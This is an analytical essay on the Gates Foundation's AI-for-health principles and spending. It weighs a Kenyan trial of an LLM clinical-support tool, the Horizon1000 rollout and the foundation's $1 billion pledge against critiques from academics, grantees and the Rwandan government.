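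There is still a decent argument for using the tool. The model cost four cents a patient, and the researchers' best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, or $8 per failure prevented if that estimate is right. A health ministry could reasonably adopt the tool on that basis without waiting for statistical significance. However, the four cents exclude the cost of the records system, and the true effect may be zero. Penda's urban clinics also have regular audits and electronic records, while a rural public clinic may have more errors to catch but lack the reliable connection the tool needs.

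The trial does well on several of Suzman's other principles. Patients gave written consent after learning that clinicians might use AI, and Penda removed their names before the model processed the notes. The researchers published the full instructions given to the model and promised to release anonymised data. Penda's clinicians had helped shape the tool. The trial does less well on ownership, because OpenAI owns the model, although Penda can replace it with another.

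Kenya's medical device regulator decided the tool was outside its remit, so Suzman's promise to follow existing regulations added little protection here. The safeguards came mainly from ethics committees, data protection law and the researchers' safety board.

### From $5 million to $1 billion

In 2026 the foundation's commitments became much larger:

- In January it announced Horizon1000 with OpenAI. Jerving (2026), in *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health*, reported that the two would commit up to $50 million in money, technology and technical support, and work in 1,000 clinics by 2028. That is at most $50,000 a clinic. Rwanda comes first, with Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria to follow.
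- In February it and two other funders launched their $60 million programme of local evaluations, called Evidence for AI in Health.
- In September came the $1 billion pledge. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B*, put the shares at roughly $400 million each for education and health and $100 million each for agriculture and language data. Pollard also reported that Anthropic was working with the foundation to speed up vaccine development and to improve the information its chatbot has about local crops.

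Some of these sums may overlap, so they should not be added together.

The order of events does not fit the stepwise rule very well. The foundation announced Horizon1000 five months before the results of its Kenyan trial came out. It may already have known them, because the researchers had initial results by July 2025, but those justified more testing rather than rapid expansion. The tools also differ. Gates described a patient talking to an AI application before the visit and asking it follow-up questions at home. AI Consult's output reaches the patient only through a clinician, so the trial is poor evidence that a patient can safely use such an application alone.

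In February 2026 the Gates Foundation acknowledged "limited evidence on the health, social, and economic impacts" of AI in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs). It cited a review that found 86 randomised trials of AI health tools, only four of them in LMICs. The foundation made its $1 billion pledge seven months later, too soon to have learned much from the new evaluations. Among the projects it promised to support was a tool that checks clinicians' reports for overlooked symptoms. AI Consult does much the same job, and the foundation's own trial had just failed to show that AI Consult reduced treatment failures.

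The foundation can fairly reply that it paid for a hard test and left the researchers free to publish a disappointing result. The trial raised no safety concerns, although it was too small to rule out rare harms. Horizon1000 is starting in one country, and Jerving reported that Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, told the World Economic Forum her government was choosing "a handful of use cases" to expand. That is close to what Suzman promised in 2023. Collecting language data carries less immediate risk than giving medical advice, so there is less reason to wait for trials first.

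Gates, however, wrote in August 2026 that "all of our work" would "take full advantage of AI", which is much broader than a confined set of uses. If the three funders split the $60 million for evaluation equally, the foundation's share is $20 million, only 5% of what it has pledged for AI in health. The health projects may include other money for evaluation. The Kenyan trial can't justify spending $400 million on education.

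On the whole, the foundation followed its stepwise rule in 2023 and 2024, then began to expand and test at the same time. This departs from the policy Suzman published, though it may be better when so many patients have no doctor.

Horizon1000 could still make up much of the difference. Penda's 16 clinics record more than 1,000 visits a day, or over 60 each. Even at 20 visits a day each, 1,000 clinics would see 139,000 patients in a week. The foundation could choose at random which clinics get the tools first and compare them with those still waiting. Randomising whole clinics would require more patients, and following them up would cost money, but it would be easy to find the number of patients that the Nairobi trial could not. Rwanda is the obvious place to do this, before the programme moves on to the other three countries.

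## How outsiders have responded

Few people outside the foundation seem to have published a response to the principles themselves. Beasley reported the 2023 version as news. The 2026 statement appears to have drawn no published criticism as of early December, about six weeks after its release. Outsiders have written far more about the foundation's AI grants, its partnerships with technology companies and its influence on global health. Many academics criticise medical AI in poorer countries without naming the foundation. Their arguments are still relevant to the principles because Suzman made promises about the same problems.

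### The "magic bullet" editorial

Jonathan Shaffer, Arsenii Alenichev and Marlyn Faure published the most direct attack, *The Gates Foundation's new AI initiative*, in the journal BMJ Global Health in November 2023. They were responding to the August announcement of 48 LLM projects rather than to Suzman's text. Shaffer is a sociologist at the University of Vermont, Alenichev works at an ethics centre in Oxford, and Faure belongs to the Ethics Lab at the University of Cape Town, where Brey earned his degrees.

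They wrote that the foundation had long championed "magic bullet" technical solutions to problems with historical and political causes. Suppose a woman bleeds to death after giving birth because the nearest hospital had no blood in stock. An app that detected her risk a week earlier might have saved her by sending her to a better hospital. But the government would still have left the nearest hospital without blood for the next woman.

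This objection is stronger against AI than against technology in general. Vaccination eradicated smallpox without ending poverty or reforming health ministries, so a technical fix can do enormous good without political change. But a vaccine works on its own once injected, while a diagnostic tool helps only if the patient can then get the right treatment, so the tool is a much worse candidate for a magic bullet.

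Shaffer and colleagues also warned against the "unfettered imposition" of these tools on fragile health systems. "Imposition" is unfair to the first grants in one respect, because applicants chose their own problems and teams in LMICs had to do most of the work. But the foundation had already decided that the answer would involve an LLM, so a midwife who thought her clinic needed a second midwife could not apply for money to hire one. In his co-design principle, Suzman likewise promises people a part in designing AI programmes but not the choice of spending the money on something else.

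The word "unfettered" is harder to defend, because the first grants were limited and Suzman promised to expand step by step. That promise was a reasonable reply in 2023, but it is a weaker one now that the foundation is expanding and testing at the same time.

Shaffer and colleagues warned in their editorial that the tools risked doing "far more harm than good". The evidence so far doesn't support a claim that strong, since the foundation's Kenyan trial raised no safety concerns. But they were worried about health systems much weaker than the private chain of Nairobi clinics where the trial took place.

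The three academics insisted that they were not Luddites. They wrote that new technology had often helped those with "access and control over their use". On paper, Suzman's principle of equitable access covers both access and control, since it mentions ownership as well as distribution. The Gates Foundation's later African call for proposals, *Catalyzing Equitable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use to Improve Global Health*, asked for solutions that were "locally driven and owned".

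Local ownership of an app gives only partial control, however. If a Ugandan team builds a service on a foreign company's model, the company can retire the version that the team tested. The foundation's other answer is the external advisory board that Brey was helping to set up. Even an excellent board would not resolve an objection about democratic control, because the foundation picks the members and they advise the foundation. A national regulator could do more, but Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

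The foundation has a better answer on bias, another common reason to expect harm from medical AI. *Equitable intelligence for Africa* (Bain and Njei, 2025) gives the example of skin cancer software that was trained mostly on light skin and performed poorly in African patients. Bain and Njei want African researchers to train models on African data, as does Brey, and the foundation is now paying for language data. That should reduce bias but not remove it, because models trained on clinic records will still have very little data on people who never reach a clinic.

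### Health systems first

Shaffer returned to the subject with 11 co-authors in *Building health systems capable of leveraging AI* (McCoy, Bihorac and colleagues, 2025). They do not single out the Gates Foundation, but they develop the argument about fragile systems in much more detail. They cite the physician and anthropologist Paul Farmer, who held that good care needs staff, stuff, space, systems and support. They point out that an AI tool might predict sepsis perfectly and still save nobody in a hospital without antibiotics and fluids.

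Their best real example comes from Thailand. A Google model detected diabetic eye disease very well in initial tests, but in Thai clinics it ran into poor lighting, unreliable internet, gaps in staff training and patients who did not trust it. Brey's four levels of evaluation would catch most of these problems, but someone would still have to pay to fix them, for example by improving a clinic's lighting.

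McCoy and colleagues therefore want funders to match their spending on technology with a "proportional investment" in the underlying health system. They don't specify the proportion. If it were dollar for dollar, Horizon1000 would need up to another $50 million. Suzman's principles include no such commitment.

Veronica Namaganda, who spent four years working with digital health tools in Uganda, applied a similar argument to Horizon1000. In *The AI revolution in African healthcare*, Namaganda (2026) called the new money "exciting news" at a time of falling aid, but accused its backers of getting the order wrong. About a billion people depend on health facilities with unreliable electricity or none, she wrote, and only 23% of people in low-income countries use the internet. Her figures on health workers' computer skills in rural Ghana and Tanzania are old, dating from 2011.

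A 2022 survey of 47 African countries found 1.55 health workers per 1,000 people, compared with the 4.45 that the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends. At those rates, a district of 100,000 people would have 155 workers and need 445. If an AI tool let each worker see 10% more patients, the gain would be equivalent to 15 or 16 more workers in a district that is short 290.

That calculation can also support the foundation, because nobody can train 290 nurses by next year and 15 extra would be welcome in the meantime. A lack of reliable electricity does not necessarily rule out AI either. Devex's *GenAI for global health*, an opinion piece, describes innovators testing small models that could run on personal devices. A health worker could charge a phone from a solar panel and run the model without an internet connection. Small models tend to be less accurate than large ones, so developers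 would have to test them separately rather than rely on results from GPT-4o.

The foundation could also avoid the problem by choosing clinics that already have power and internet. This would be sensible for a pilot, but it would send the newest help to patients who are already better served, which Suzman said he wanted to avoid.

Much of the dispute is about whether AI takes money from basic care. The foundation's AI pledge is about $500 million a year, or roughly 6% of its 2026 budget of about $9 billion, so most of its spending still goes elsewhere. The risk may be greater with governments, which could use the promise of cheap AI care to justify cutting nursing budgets. Sekalala and Chatikobo (2024) warn in *Colonialism in the new digital health agenda*, citing the BMJ Global Health editorial, that talk of cheap, rapid AI care relieves governments of responsibility for investing in health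 systems.

Suzman has answered this point fairly well. He conceded to Bishop that AI cannot replace the lost aid. He told Pollard, "We haven't given up on the U.S.," and said he would keep pressing Congress and the Trump administration to lead on foreign assistance.

### Colonial patterns

Sharifah Sekalala and Tatenda Chatikobo, of the University of Warwick's law school, see a broader pattern they call "digital health coloniality", in which poorer countries supply data, companies and foundations in rich countries own the resulting products, and the poorer countries then pay to use them. They add that large donors can draw staff and money away from other health priorities with very little scrutiny.

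They also criticise approaches to privacy that rely on each person's consent. Suzman's privacy principle takes this approach, but some harms fall on a group. Suppose most people in a fishing village agree to share their anonymous HIV results, and researchers report that the village has a very high infection rate. Employers might then avoid everyone from the village, including those who refused. Sekalala and Chatikobo want communities to have a say in decisions about sharing data, which Suzman's consent forms and opt-outs don't provide. The foundation's language commitment of September 2026 comes closer, because it promises some local ownership.

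Kakraba, Agyemang and Srivastav (2026), in *Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health*, make the same complaint about AI Consult, the Kenyan tool that the foundation later paid to test. They write that patient data went to OpenAI's servers "to train and refine models". They cite no source, and the claim is probably wrong, because OpenAI's policy since March 2023 has been not to train on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in.

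Their complaint about ownership is still valid despite the mistake. Kenya's health system got no share in the model and no say over how it works. Kakraba and colleagues want communities to have binding authority to block a deployment, which goes far beyond the foundation's promises of partnership. Trevor Mundel's essay for Microsoft comes closest to that demand, with its idea of letting communities set limits on bias.

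One of their remedies is federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the model changes to a central server, which combines them. The records never leave the hospital. This would help with privacy, but whoever runs the server could still own the finished model, so hospitals would also need a contract covering ownership.

The failure of the British company Babylon is better evidence of the danger of dependence. Babylon ran a large digital health service in Rwanda until it collapsed in 2023. The University of Cape Town's *Who Governs the Algorithm?* (2026) asks what guarantees patients had once the company could no longer meet its obligations, and whether anyone could use their data to train other products. Horizon1000 is starting in the same country with another private company. The foundation should be able to answer both questions for it,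 although Suzman's equitable access principle doesn't require the foundation to do so.

These criticisms are common in the research literature. *Between the hype and harm*, a review of work on AI and health in sub-Saharan Africa, found concerns in several sources about foreign developers and the unequal sharing of benefits. Most of this work, however, explains how harm could arise without estimating how often it does.

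Critics also object to the foundation's power over public institutions. *Quid Pro Quo?* (Mannion and Speed, 2025) describes their fear that philanthropy on this scale lets an unelected elite set priorities. It also reports the argument in favour, that such philanthropy can deliver health technologies at lower cost and attract new investment. An expert quoted by Undark (2025) said the foundation's "deep pockets" allow it to set much of the WHO's agenda. Neither source is mainly about AI, but the problem applies there too, because even if the foundation follows all six of its principles, it decided without asking voters that AI should get $1 billion.

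### Gates's ties to the industry

According to Pollard, Bill Gates acknowledged a "potential bias" in August 2026 because he still has financial ties to the technology industry, where he made a fortune of more than $100 billion. He says profit does not motivate his views, and he has promised to give the foundation 99% of his remaining wealth. If he does, he will keep only about $10 million of every $1 billion his technology holdings gain, so personal greed is an unconvincing explanation for his enthusiasm for AI.

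But a conflict of interest doesn't require greed. Gates spent his career building a software company and may overrate software. The foundation also depends on AI companies for models, technical help and money. OpenAI shares the cost of Horizon1000, and Google's charitable arm and Microsoft helped launch a call for African language projects. Suzman confirmed to Pollard that he was talking to the major AI companies about how their leaders should invest the fortunes they are expected to make. Because the foundation hopes to influence where that money goes, it has a reason to avoid offending those leaders.

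There is no public evidence that these ties have changed a grant or suppressed a result, and the publication of the disappointing Kenyan trial counts in the foundation's favour. But the grant records that Suzman offers under the principle of transparency are not enough to judge the partnerships. Outsiders would need to see the contracts, including the terms on who gets the data and whether a company can delay publication.

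Pollard also observed that the foundation focuses less on funding safeguards than on spreading AI's benefits. The budget supports this, since the shares he reported for health, education, agriculture and language data add up to the full $1 billion, with no separate share for preventing misuse. Yet Gates had warned the month before that AI would help people carry out fraud, cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Some of this spending, such as on testing medical advice, does make tools safer. A health charity is not the obvious body to stop cyberattacks, but the foundation could do a lot about bioterrorism because it has so much experience of infectious disease.

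### Who has welcomed the work

The most important supporter is the Rwandan government. Its technology minister, Paula Ingabire, wants decision-support tools for the country's more than 60,000 community health workers, Medical Device Network reported. About 70% of the cases they see are malaria, according to a news report quoted in HIFA's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026). Rwanda hopes AI will improve diagnosis and predict where cases will occur. A cheap blood test already detects malaria, so an AI tool may be more useful for patients who test negative.

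Rwanda stands to gain money and technology from the partnership, so its approval is not independent. But unlike an academic in Vermont or Oxford, its government has to run the clinics. According to Jerving, Peter Sands appeared with Gates at the World Economic Forum and argued that poorer countries could overtake richer ones in using AI for health. Sands runs the Global Fund, to which the foundation is a major donor.

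Grantees have been enthusiastic too. The Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University in South Africa called Gates's 20-year spending plan "an inspiring announcement from a key funder". The lab has used foundation money to build AI tools that help officials compare and summarise policies. It is open about the funding, but the praise appeared on its own website, where few organisations criticise a key funder.

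Critics can also have a stake. Neil Pakenham-Walsh, who coordinates the health information network HIFA, responded to Horizon1000 by asking for rigorous research on each component rather than "a technical fix". In the same comment, he asked the foundation or OpenAI to support his network's plan, whose first activity would cost $10,000. Wellcome funded the BMJ Global Health editorial, according to the editorial's publication record, and later joined the foundation in paying for evaluations of AI health tools.

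Luchuo Engelbert Bain, of the African Population and Health Research Center in Nairobi, and Basile Njei of Yale take a position close to the foundation's without mentioning it. They think AI could make up for shortages of specialists and help community health workers, and that Africa would fall further behind if it didn't invest. But their support is conditional, and they want an index that scores AI projects on the diversity of their data, fairness, transparency, oversight and the sharing of benefits and ownership. Most of these criteria appear in Suzman's principles, but the index would add a score that governments could use to compare projects and refuse the worse ones.
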